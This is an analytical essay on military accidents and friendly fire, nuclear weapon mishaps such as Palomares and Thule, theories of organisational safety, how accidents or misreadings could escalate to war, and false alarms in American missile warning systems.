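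The shares are similar even though the levels of danger were very different. In Vietnam, about 410 of every 100,000 Americans serving for a year died from non-hostile causes. In the first four years in Iraq, the figure was about 80. Yet the non-hostile share was slightly higher in Iraq, because the rate of hostile deaths had fallen even more. As with friendly fire, the percentage depends heavily on how many casualties the enemy inflicts.

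Goldberg asked how many of the non-hostile deaths would have happened anyway. For comparison he used the death rate in the American armed forces from 1997 to 2000, which was 53.0 per 100,000 people a year from all causes. He subtracted this from the non-hostile rate in each war and multiplied the difference by the number of years that troops had spent there:

- Iraq: (69.3 − 53.0) per 100,000 × 1.34 million troop-years = 218 excess deaths.
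- Afghanistan: (90.3 − 53.0) per 100,000 × about 550,000 troop-years = 206 excess deaths.

By this estimate, roughly three-quarters of the non-hostile deaths in Iraq and three-fifths of those in Afghanistan would have occurred among the same number of people in peacetime. Nearly all the excess deaths in Iraq came before April 2007. Until then, the non-hostile death rate was 54 percent above the peacetime level. Afterward the rate was 54.8, almost the same as at home. The Army Air Forces' accident rate had also risen early in a war and then fallen, but the effect in Iraq was much smaller and slower, and the paper does not identify its cause.

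The estimate probably understates how dangerous the work was. The peacetime rate includes deaths from commuting and weekend driving, which troops in Iraq had far fewer chances to do. If their death rate still matched the one at home, other hazards must have killed them at a higher rate in Iraq.

### Aircraft in the 2026 Iran war

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged between 28 February and early October. Despite the title, some of these aircraft had no contact with the enemy. The report groups them by type of aircraft, but its notes and Military Times' *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (2026) give most of the causes.

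| Cause | Number | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy action | 23 | 9 F-15E fighters, 5 KC-135 tankers, 3 MQ-1 drones, 2 A-10 attack aircraft, and one each of the F-35A fighter, E-3 radar aircraft, HH-60W rescue helicopter and AH-64 attack helicopter |
| Friendly fire | 3 | F-15Es over Kuwait |
| Destroyed by American troops | 6 | 2 MC-130J transports, 4 AH-6 helicopters |
| Accident | 3 | 2 KC-135s in one incident, 1 MH-60 helicopter |
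| Cause not given | 46 | 45 MQ-9 Reaper drones, 1 MQ-4C drone |

The last row prevents any firm conclusion about the whole list. A US official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some of the Reapers crashed because their operators lost the communications link, but did not say how many (*U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones*, 2026). Known accidents make up 4 percent of the list, but the share would be 60 percent if every aircraft in the last row had also crashed by accident. The true share is between these figures, because the official also implied that Iran or its allies shot down at least some of the Reapers.

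Some of the other rows also involve judgement. Central Command ruled out hostile and friendly fire in the tanker incident, and the Navy saw no sign of hostile action when the MH-60 went down, so both were probably accidents, though their causes have not been established. The two MC-130Js had flown commandos into Iran to rescue an airman. They broke down and could not take off, so American troops blew them up. An analyst looking for the first cause would class these losses as mechanical failures, but could also trace them back to the Iranian fire that brought down the airman's F-15E and led to the rescue.

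Counting damaged aircraft together with destroyed ones also makes the enemy's share look larger. Eight of the F-15Es suffered light damage in one missile strike and returned to service. Only 14 aircraft with crews were clearly destroyed. Enemy fire destroyed three, the same number as friendly fire, while accidents destroyed two and American troops destroyed six. The E-3 may be a fifteenth, since several news outlets reported it destroyed, but the research service still lists it as damaged. These numbers are small, and all three friendly-fire losses happened in a single encounter.

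The accidents were the deadliest events. All six people aboard the tanker that crashed in Iraq died, as did one of the four on the MH-60. Military Times mentions no other deaths among the crews of the listed aircraft.

These figures don't give an accident rate, because the list doesn't include flying hours or the number of missions. The list also lacks an independent check. According to Scripps News' *US has lost or sustained damage to 81 aircraft*, the Pentagon inspector general's report took some of its numbers from earlier versions of the list, and the October version draws on the inspector general.

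### When the aircraft carries a nuclear weapon

The crash of an aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon is a different kind of hazard. The Defense Department's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* describes 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, most of them involving aircraft. In several cases the conventional explosives inside a weapon went off, but no accident caused a nuclear explosion.

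The 32 accidents are a minimum, because the department counted events such as the loss, burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon and left out many lesser mishaps. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser reported on a study by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of each American nuclear weapon. It found that about 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents by early 1968. Sandia's number is higher mostly because its study used a broader definition.

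Nuclear-armed bombers spent many hours in the air because of airborne alert. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, feared that Soviet missiles would destroy its aircraft on the ground, so in the 1960s it kept some armed B-52s flying around the clock. A dozen bombers aloft at all times would fly about 105,000 hours a year. Even at one crash per 100,000 hours, a far lower rate than the Army Air Forces had in the 1940s, such a force would lose, on average, about one armed bomber a year.

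On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its tanker while refuelling above Palomares in Spain. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them detonated and scattered plutonium over farmland. A third landed almost intact, and the Navy took nearly three months to find the fourth and lift it from the sea.

Two years later, on 21 January 1968, foam cushions too close to a heating vent caught fire aboard a B-52 near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. Six of the seven crew members survived, but the bomber crashed on the sea ice, where the explosives in its four bombs detonated and spread plutonium. Strategic Air Command then stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert. Of the 32 accidents on the official list, 31 had happened by the end of that year. Safer weapon designs and the growing role of missiles, as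 well as the end of the alert flights, helped make accidents rarer.

Engineers disagree about how close any of the accidents came to a nuclear explosion. The best-known case is from January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In one of them, several of the steps that lead to detonation took place as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Others accept the same facts but see them as evidence of good design rather than danger, because the switch was there for exactly that purpose and it worked.

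### Why complicated systems fail

Two schools of thought about organisations lead to opposite expectations here. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the more pessimistic one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow's argument goes like this:

1. Every large system contains parts and people that fail from time to time, and most of the failures are trivial.
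2. In some systems the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Perrow calls this interactive complexity. Two trivial failures can then combine into something nobody has rehearsed.
3. Some systems are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack. Trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening.
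4. A system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however well its staff perform.
5. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts and new ways for them to interact.

"Normal" here means the accident follows from the nature of the system, though it could still be very rare. At Three Mile Island, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not deliver any because someone had left their valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little, and cut the emergency supply.

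Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central control, because there is no time to improvise. He doubted that an organisation could have both that freedom and that control.

The optimistic school, high reliability theory, grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others. They studied air traffic control, a power company and US Navy aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan later summarised the conditions for success described by them and like-minded scholars. Leaders must put safety first and fund it. Parts and people need backups. Staff need constant training and a shared culture that allows them to act on their own. The organisation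 must learn from mistakes, including simulated ones.

A carrier's flight deck shows how this can overcome Perrow's dilemma. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, yet even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. Several people watch each step, and crews practise so often that they can hand authority to whoever has the relevant knowledge and return it afterwards.

Suppose a safeguard and its backup each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If their failures are independent, both will fail only once in a million times. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in 20,000 times, which is 50 times as often. Perrow expects such shared causes to be common and hard to find in advance, while high reliability theorists expect a careful organisation to find many of them.

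Accident rates for most aircraft fell sharply within three years, which gives the optimists some support. But the Army Air Forces had more than 50,000 accidents to learn from, while Strategic Air Command had only a few dozen serious ones with nuclear weapons.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear operations. He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists, because the armed forces had money, discipline and a very strong reason to avoid mistakes, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. Finding serious safety failures in declassified files and interviews would therefore be strong evidence for Perrow's theory.

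He found many. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on test missiles at Vandenberg in California, then went ahead with a scheduled test launch from the same base. At Malmstrom in Montana, officers rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service and worked around safeguards meant to stop a single crew from launching them. These people were competent and trying hard to make the force ready, but their efforts weakened the protection against an unauthorised launch.

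Sagan's analysis of Thule gives the clearest example of a backup that created a danger. The base had a large radar to detect Soviet missiles, and a Soviet attack might begin by destroying it. If commanders lost contact with Thule, they would need to know whether a bomb or a broken cable was the cause, so they kept a B-52 circling nearby whose crew could look at the base and report. Sensors around the base would also signal a nuclear explosion.

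The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed into the base, communications could have failed and the crew could not have reported. If one of the weapons had also produced a nuclear explosion, the sensors would have signalled it. Commanders would then have received three apparently independent signs of a Soviet attack from a single American accident. The aircraft actually came down several miles away, and there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered that such a crash could look like a Soviet attack.

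Sagan also found that the organisations learned less than the optimists would expect. Secrecy kept reports from people who could have used them, units had reasons to hide embarrassing errors, and investigators tended to blame an individual operator instead of the design. He therefore added politics to Perrow's account, arguing that safety competes with the careers and rival priorities that people inside an organisation want to protect. He concluded that the evidence favoured normal accidents theory, and that luck was part of the reason there had been no disaster.

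Perrow welcomed Sagan's book as an improvement on his own theory. La Porte replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994) that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. The group had described how certain organisations achieved unusually safe results and how much effort that took. On this reading, the two theories answer different questions, and Sagan was wrong to treat them as rivals. That is a fair complaint about how Sagan labelled the theories, but it doesn't affect his findings about nuclear operations.

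Sagan searched for failures without knowing how many alerts, flights and maintenance jobs had gone well. His cases prove that dangerous combinations of errors occurred in a well-run force, but they cannot show how often. Collections of friendly-fire incidents have the same weakness. Normal accidents theory has trouble with frequency too. If it predicts only that a disaster will happen at some point, no period without one can refute it. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins also argued in 1999 that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling well enough for anyone to measure them.

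The engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), argued that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers intended, but a system can cause harm even when every part is reliable. For nuclear forces the two aims can conflict, because a measure that keeps the weapons ready for a valid order can also make an accident more likely. Airborne alert made it more likely that some bombers would survive a Soviet attack by keeping them in the air over other countries, armed with hydrogen bombs.

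## How an accident or a misreading can lead to escalation

When the B-52 crashed near Thule in 1968, nobody in Washington or Moscow took it for an attack, so it remained an accident. For an accident to start a war, several more things have to go wrong:

1. Something happens that nobody in authority intended, such as a stray flight or an unordered missile launch.
2. The other side detects it.
3. The other side reads it as deliberate.
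4. Its leaders feel that they must respond, and soon.
5. Their response looks like aggression to the first side and confirms what it already feared.

The two sides then switch roles, and the first side has to interpret the other's response. This happened on Guam in 1944, when two American battalions mortared each other. The process can also start at the third step, without any accident, if one side mistakes an exercise or a patrol for the start of an attack.

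### Where the process can stop

Safety measures make the first step less likely, and in a crisis governments can also cancel flights and tests that might stray towards the opponent. Most accidents stop at the second step because the opponent doesn't see them. Partial detection is more dangerous than no detection or full detection, because a radar operator who sees an aircraft's track but not its type or purpose has to guess.

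At the third step, the side that had the accident can explain it to the other side. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. But an attacker could offer the same explanation, so the explanation is more believable if the other side can check it, or if the event makes little sense as an attack.

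Leaders face less pressure at the fourth step when their country's forces can survive a first strike. Earlier public threats increase the pressure by making it embarrassing to back down. At the last step, leaders who decide to respond can choose a limited or non-military response, which the other side is less likely to mistake for the start of a larger attack.

The chances at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident has a one in ten chance of passing each of the four later steps. Then one accident in 10,000 would pass all four. If a crisis raised each chance to one in two, one in 16 would. A crisis probably would raise them all at once, because it puts more forces on alert and makes everyone more suspicious and hurried. A long peacetime record of harmless accidents is therefore a poor guide to what an accident would do in a crisis.

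### Seeing what one expects

The third step has attracted the most research. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe. He cited an experiment in which people looked at playing cards, some printed in the wrong colour. They took longer to recognise the miscoloured cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had settled on an answer, they seldom changed it.

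Jervis also proposed that people see an opponent's behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. They know their own government's muddles at first hand, but they see only the results of the other government's work and look for a plan behind them. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved more provocatively than their governments wished. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's provocations were official policy. He also thought that statesmen overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. A government can therefore mistake an enemy's stray aircraft for a deliberate probe, even if it would blame incompetence had the aircraft been its own.

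He did not consider the habit irrational. Evidence about intentions is nearly always ambiguous, and someone who revised their beliefs after every report would never hold a useful belief. Churchill and Chamberlain both fitted each German move into a view they already held, though only Churchill was right about Hitler.

An officer who doubts a nuclear alarm may therefore be no more open-minded than one who believes it. He may simply have expected peace. That expectation still protects against false alarms when it is right, but the protection is weaker in a war, when officers on both sides expect the worst.

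### Which misperceptions can cause a war

Many misperceptions do no harm. The political scientist Jack Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, sorted the dangerous ones by what people get wrong, which may be the capabilities or the intentions of an adversary or of a third state. Each error leads to war by its own route:

- A government that underestimates an enemy's strength may attack out of overconfidence.
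- A government that overestimates an enemy's hostility may arm itself and provoke the other side into doing the same, or may strike first against an attack that was never coming.
- A government that underestimates hostility may fail to prepare or to deter.

Levy gave most weight to errors about capabilities. He cited a count in which the states that started interstate wars since 1816 lost 30 to 35 percent of them. But losing does not prove that the attacker miscalculated. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, pointed out that Japan's leaders attacked in 1941 partly because giving up their domination of China seemed worse to them than the risk of defeat.

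An accident mostly contributes to the second error, exaggerating an adversary's hostility. Levy warned that this error's effect is hard to prove, because the conflict that produced the crisis may also cause both the false belief and the first strike. If two states were already close to war over a real dispute, an accident might change little except when the war started.

Jervis set a stricter condition for nuclear powers. Both sides would prefer almost any outcome to an all-out nuclear war, so he found it hard to see how one could start unless a leader had concluded that it was inevitable and imminent. That leader would then have to choose between striking first and being struck first, and striking first could look slightly better because command systems are vulnerable. Expecting war can also help cause it, because each side's estimate of the chance of war depends on what it thinks the other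 side expects.

Jervis drew on a finding from psychology that people will gamble to avoid a certain loss. Most people prefer a certain $10 to a 20 percent chance of $55, but they would rather risk a 20 percent chance of losing $55 than accept a certain loss of $10, although the gamble costs them $11 on average. A leader who regards an enemy attack as nearly certain might likewise gamble on a first strike that offers a slim chance of escaping harm. The same dislike of certain losses could hold a leader back if striking seemed sure to bring retaliation while waiting left some chance of peace. Jervis thought situations this bleak were extremely rare. Even in the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war, by which he seems to have meant any armed conflict, at no more than 50 percent.

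### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Even without an accident, a conventional war can make such fears more reasonable. The political scientist Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) examined the seas north of Norway, where NATO navies planned to hunt Soviet attack submarines. Soviet missile submarines sheltered in the same waters, and crews could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. A campaign to protect Atlantic shipping could therefore have sunk part of the Soviet nuclear force. Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) extended the argument to land and air warfare. For example, bombing air-defence radars to clear a path for aircraft can also leave an opponent less able to see a nuclear attack coming.

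This kind of inadvertent escalation is harder to stop at the third step than an accident is, because the opponent's nuclear forces really are shrinking and its reading of the attacks is partly right. Planners have a better chance of preventing it earlier, by removing certain targets from the list or at least telling political leaders what the attacks would put at risk.

*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge, 2017) applies Posen's reasoning to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. *Article Review 85* (Leveringhaus, 2017) lists the four kinds of target in Talmadge's framework: nuclear weapons and their components, the platforms that deliver them, the conventional forces that support them, and the networks that carry information and orders. Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a state that prepares one for a conventional strike may lead its enemy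 to fear a nuclear strike (Atlantic Council, 2021).

Talmadge concluded that even intense American operations were unlikely to threaten China's land-based intercontinental missiles directly, but that Chinese leaders might not believe this during a war. Leveringhaus considers the claim about Chinese leaders the weakest part of the argument, because the evidence for it comes from strategists and not from the leaders who would decide.

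*Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, an article in *International Security*, rates the risk that a major conventional war between the two countries would inadvertently become nuclear as extremely low. It considers three routes: a fear of losing weapons before they can be used, an unauthorised or accidental launch, and an attempt to limit damage by striking first. Forecasters working with the Open Nuclear Network (2026) put the chance of a nuclear exchange between China and the United States by 2030 at 1.3 percent, rising to 3.4 percent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region. Their forecast covers every route to nuclear use and includes the chance that no war happens, so it neither supports nor contradicts the article's rating. Both are expert judgements, and there has never been a nuclear exchange between the two countries to test them against.

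### Two U-2s in one day

On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, two American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft set off the process separately.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby flew from Alaska towards the North Pole to sample the air for debris from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by, and he strayed over the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102s took off to escort him home. Because of the crisis alert, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and Sagan found that little except the pilots' discipline prevented their use. The Soviet and American fighters never met, and Maultsby, out of fuel, glided back to Alaska. The next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that such an intruder could easily be mistaken for a nuclear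 bomber. Khrushchev did not act on that possibility, and a lone aircraft that dropped nothing and flew away was weak evidence of an attack.

The second case went further, reaching the fourth step. A Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island had given the order without Moscow's authorisation, after failing to reach their commander. In Washington, Kennedy and his advisers took the shot as an escalation by the Soviet leadership, much as Jervis's hypothesis about exaggerated coordination would predict. They had already agreed, four days earlier, to attack the missile site responsible if a U-2 was lost.

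Nobody in Washington corrected the misreading in time, but Kennedy stopped the escalation by setting aside the agreed response while a settlement was still possible. That same day, American destroyers were harassing the Soviet submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next morning, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. An automatic system built to carry out the agreed policy would have attacked the site. A hotter-tempered president might have attacked it too, and several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to.

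### The dispute over Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Nothing went wrong in the exercise, but Soviet leaders may have thought it was cover for a real attack.

Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been watching for signs of a surprise nuclear strike. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, later described urgent messages from Moscow during NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland also raised their readiness. In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones, editor of the documentary history *Able Archer 83* (2016), takes a similarly serious view of the danger.

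The historian Simon Miles disagrees in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020). He uses records from the former Soviet bloc to argue that Moscow followed the exercise closely and understood that it was an exercise. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 had also concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) cite both Miles and Jones in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* but do not address the dispute.

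The two camps rely on different evidence. Aircraft on alert show that commanders took precautions, which they could have done without expecting an attack. The available files show no panic, which suggests that top leaders were not seriously scared, though many Soviet military records remain closed. On balance, the evidence that Able Archer nearly caused a war is weak.

Events on the Western side are clearer. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the increased Soviet readiness and advised against raising Western readiness in response. His advice kept the process from reaching the fifth step, whatever Moscow believed. The advisory board called the decision fortunate but ill-informed, because Perroots did not know how alarmed the Soviets might be. With better information, he might have recommended an alert.

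### Two airliners

On 1 September 1983, ten weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people aboard. The Boeing 747 had strayed hundreds of kilometres off its route to Seoul. The International Civil Aviation Organization later concluded that the crew had probably left the autopilot on a fixed heading instead of setting it to follow the navigation system. An American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying near Kamchatka that night, and Soviet air defence mistook the airliner for another reconnaissance aircraft. The fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, later said that he had seen rows of windows and recognised a civilian type, but reasoned that such an aircraft could easily have a military use.

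The United States then misread the Soviet action. The Reagan administration described the shootdown as the knowing destruction of an airliner, although American intelligence analysts soon concluded that the Soviets had probably not identified the plane as one. Moscow insisted that the airliner had been on a spying mission. Each government mistook what was largely the other side's confusion for a plan. But the United States responded with denunciations and modest sanctions, and the escalation stopped there. It had no forces at risk and lost nothing militarily by waiting.

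On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran was expecting retaliation. It fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 soon after take-off and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, so the aircraft's apparent direction was off by more than 100 degrees. The operator could not reach his superiors and fired without approval. American forces made a similar mistake in 1988 when they shot down Iran Air flight 655.

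No American attack was under way, so Iran's missiles hit a bystander. The countries that lost citizens demanded an explanation and compensation, but had no reason to expect Iran to attack them. Iran also denied responsibility for three days. Such denials would make it harder for an opponent to believe a prompt and honest explanation of a later accident.

### India and Pakistan

Friendly fire can contribute to escalation when people blame the enemy for it. On 27 February 2019, the day after Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan, the Indian and Pakistani air forces fought over Kashmir. During the fighting, an Indian missile battery at Srinagar shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter, killing the six men aboard and a civilian on the ground. India's air force chief admitted in October that the shootdown was "a big mistake".

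If the Indian government had blamed Pakistan for those seven deaths, it would have faced more pressure to retaliate, while Pakistan was also holding a captured Indian pilot. The public record does not show how soon Indian leaders knew the cause. Pakistan released the pilot on 1 March and the fighting died down. In another clash between nuclear powers, one side could mistake friendly fire for an enemy attack and strike back.

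On 9 March 2022, during what the Indian government called routine maintenance, an Indian unit accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that came down about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile, but it was over Pakistani territory for less than four minutes, too little time for leaders to establish what it was and consult India. India did not promptly warn Pakistan through the military hotline and acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, after Pakistan had made it public. India later dismissed three officers for not following procedure.

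Communication, the obvious safeguard at the third step, therefore failed for two days. This did not lead to escalation because there was no crisis at the time, only one missile arrived and the damage was slight. The same missile would have been much harder to dismiss on the evening of 27 February 2019. The two countries have agreed to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.

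### Doubts about accidental war

None of these events led to a nuclear war, and most military accidents have had no diplomatic consequences. Several scholars doubt that accidents or misreadings start wars. Pottinger and Turpin's chapter *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (2024) opens with a line from the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey: "No wars are unintended or 'accidental'." In Blainey's view, leaders choose war, usually because each side expects to win or at least avoid defeat, but they don't intend its length or bloodshed.

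The First World War is the usual counter-example, but some historians dispute the common belief that alliances and mobilisation timetables dragged Europe into it. The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of Blainey's book, reports his finding that leaders knew what they were doing but misjudged the odds. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that statesmen in 1914 understood that mobilisation meant war and did not simply lose control. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians, he also found that German, Russian and French leaders were all considering preventive war, or fighting now for fear of being weaker later.

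In a pre-emptive war, the attacker strikes first because it expects the enemy to attack very soon. A misread accident would most plausibly start a war in this way. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. All three also had other motives. Reiter suggested that the political damage from attacking first usually restrains leaders, however nervous they are.

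A long exchange of hostile moves does not prove that misperception caused a war. One historian argued that nobody wanted the Seven Years' War and that Britain and France stumbled into it by responding to each other's moves. Blainey replied that they had been competing for control of North America from the start. Jervis, who reports the argument, accepts that growing hostility may reveal an existing conflict.

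This is good evidence against the idea that accidents alone cause wars. It is weaker evidence against the five steps, which also include a decision. A president who launches missiles after a false alarm has chosen to do so, so by Blainey's standard the war would not be an accident. But the decision would rest on a false belief, and correcting that belief could have prevented the war.

One of Reiter's three cases involved such a misreading. As American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China would understand that they posed no threat. China intervened, and Jervis notes that American leaders then blamed the intervention on China's unremitting hostility. The three wars Reiter studied also began over days or weeks, and none began with a missile warning that left only minutes to decide.

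The danger of accidents may also help to keep the peace. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a formal study of deterrence, models conventional wars that could slip into a nuclear exchange. In some cases that possibility makes war so unattractive that a defender can deter a challenger with smaller conventional forces. Pottinger and Turpin worry that American efforts to avoid provoking Beijing could make President Xi Jinping more optimistic about a war over Taiwan. This is a reasonable objection to some forms of restraint, such as withdrawing forces, but it has little bearing on hotlines or prompt admissions of mistakes, which weaken neither side.

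### What a clean record can show

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) replies to the optimists by treating risk as probability combined with consequences. A small chance of disaster per incident can add up over many incidents. If each serious incident had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to nuclear war, and there were two such incidents a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. That would be far too high for a catastrophe of that scale, even though any single incident would almost certainly not lead to nuclear war.

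The calculation is correct, but the one in 1,000 is invented, and there is no better number from history. Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, none of which ended in a detonation. If each had carried a 21 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance that all 13 ended without it. By the usual statistical standard, the list is therefore consistent with any chance per incident from zero to just under 21 percent.

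Even that range is valid only if the incidents were alike and independent, which they were not. The list includes a computer fault, a coup and two long standoffs between India and Pakistan. Able Archer may not belong on it, and similar events in China or North Korea may be missing because those governments release so little information. A longer list would not make the estimate reliable, because adding many trivial accidents would make the average event look safer without showing what a serious one would do in a crisis.

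The cases do give better evidence about particular steps. The second and third steps have clearly failed in practice, since trained people shot down two airliners and Kennedy's advisers misread the loss of Anderson's U-2. Delayed explanations are also common. The cases give much less evidence about the last two steps between nuclear powers, because the leaders involved held back or had little reason to strike. Estimates of how often leaders would strike under greater pressure depend on very few days, above all 27 October 1962.

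## False alarms in nuclear warning systems and how to weigh them

Between January 1979 and June 1980, American duty officers held 3,850 conferences about signals in the missile warning system. They called in senior commanders four times and never called in the president. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published these figures in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), after two false alarms in June 1980. A writer can make those 18 months look like thousands of near-wars or none by choosing which figure to cite.

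### What each conference meant

Four command posts shared responsibility for judging missile warnings: NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, in Colorado; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup in Maryland. More senior people joined the assessment when a signal looked more serious.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
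|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | To deal with harmless signals or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | To decide whether a detection threatened North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders as well | To judge the threat and take first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | To decide on a response | 0 |

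Display conferences were so common because other sources of heat, in the atmosphere and on the ground, can look like missile engines on satellite sensors. Making the sensors less sensitive would have increased the risk of missing a missile. Many of the signals also came from real missiles being tested, and a conference about a test launch is not a false alarm in any useful sense. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter of 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, most of which duty officers quickly dismissed because of their direction.

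The number of possible-threat conferences is a better measure of false alarms, though still too high. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses yearly counts of 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255 for 1977 to 1983. The sixfold rise could reflect more launches, new sensors or a change in what officers recorded. Writers often quote a total of 1,152 for 1977 to 1984, which would put 1984 at 153. NORAD has released no such figures since the mid-1980s, so no public count covers the system in use today.

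Even the handful of threat assessment conferences is hard to count. The data that Barrett and colleagues use show two in each of three years and none in the other four. But on 21 June 1978, Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, reported in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that a computer mistake at a radar site had led to a seven-minute conference, the third that year. The published count is therefore too low for at least one year. Sources also disagree about 6 June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists a threat assessment conference on that date, but a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the response below that level.

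Hart and Goldwater list four conferences, one of which concerned real missiles. On 15 March 1980 a Soviet submarine launched four missiles for training, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). Another conference took place on 3 October 1979, after a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a nearby submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning. He later called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain, according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Simulated data caused one of the remaining two conferences, and a faulty computer chip caused the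 other.

### The Moon, the test data and the chip

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles approaching, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so an echo takes more than two and a half seconds to come back, and by then a radar of this kind has sent out many more pulses. If its computer times the echo from the latest pulse instead of the one that produced it, the Moon seems much closer.

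The United States did not yet have warning satellites to check the radar against. By a widely repeated account, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting, so a Soviet attack at that moment made little sense. This is the kind of outside knowledge that supporters of human judgement have in mind.

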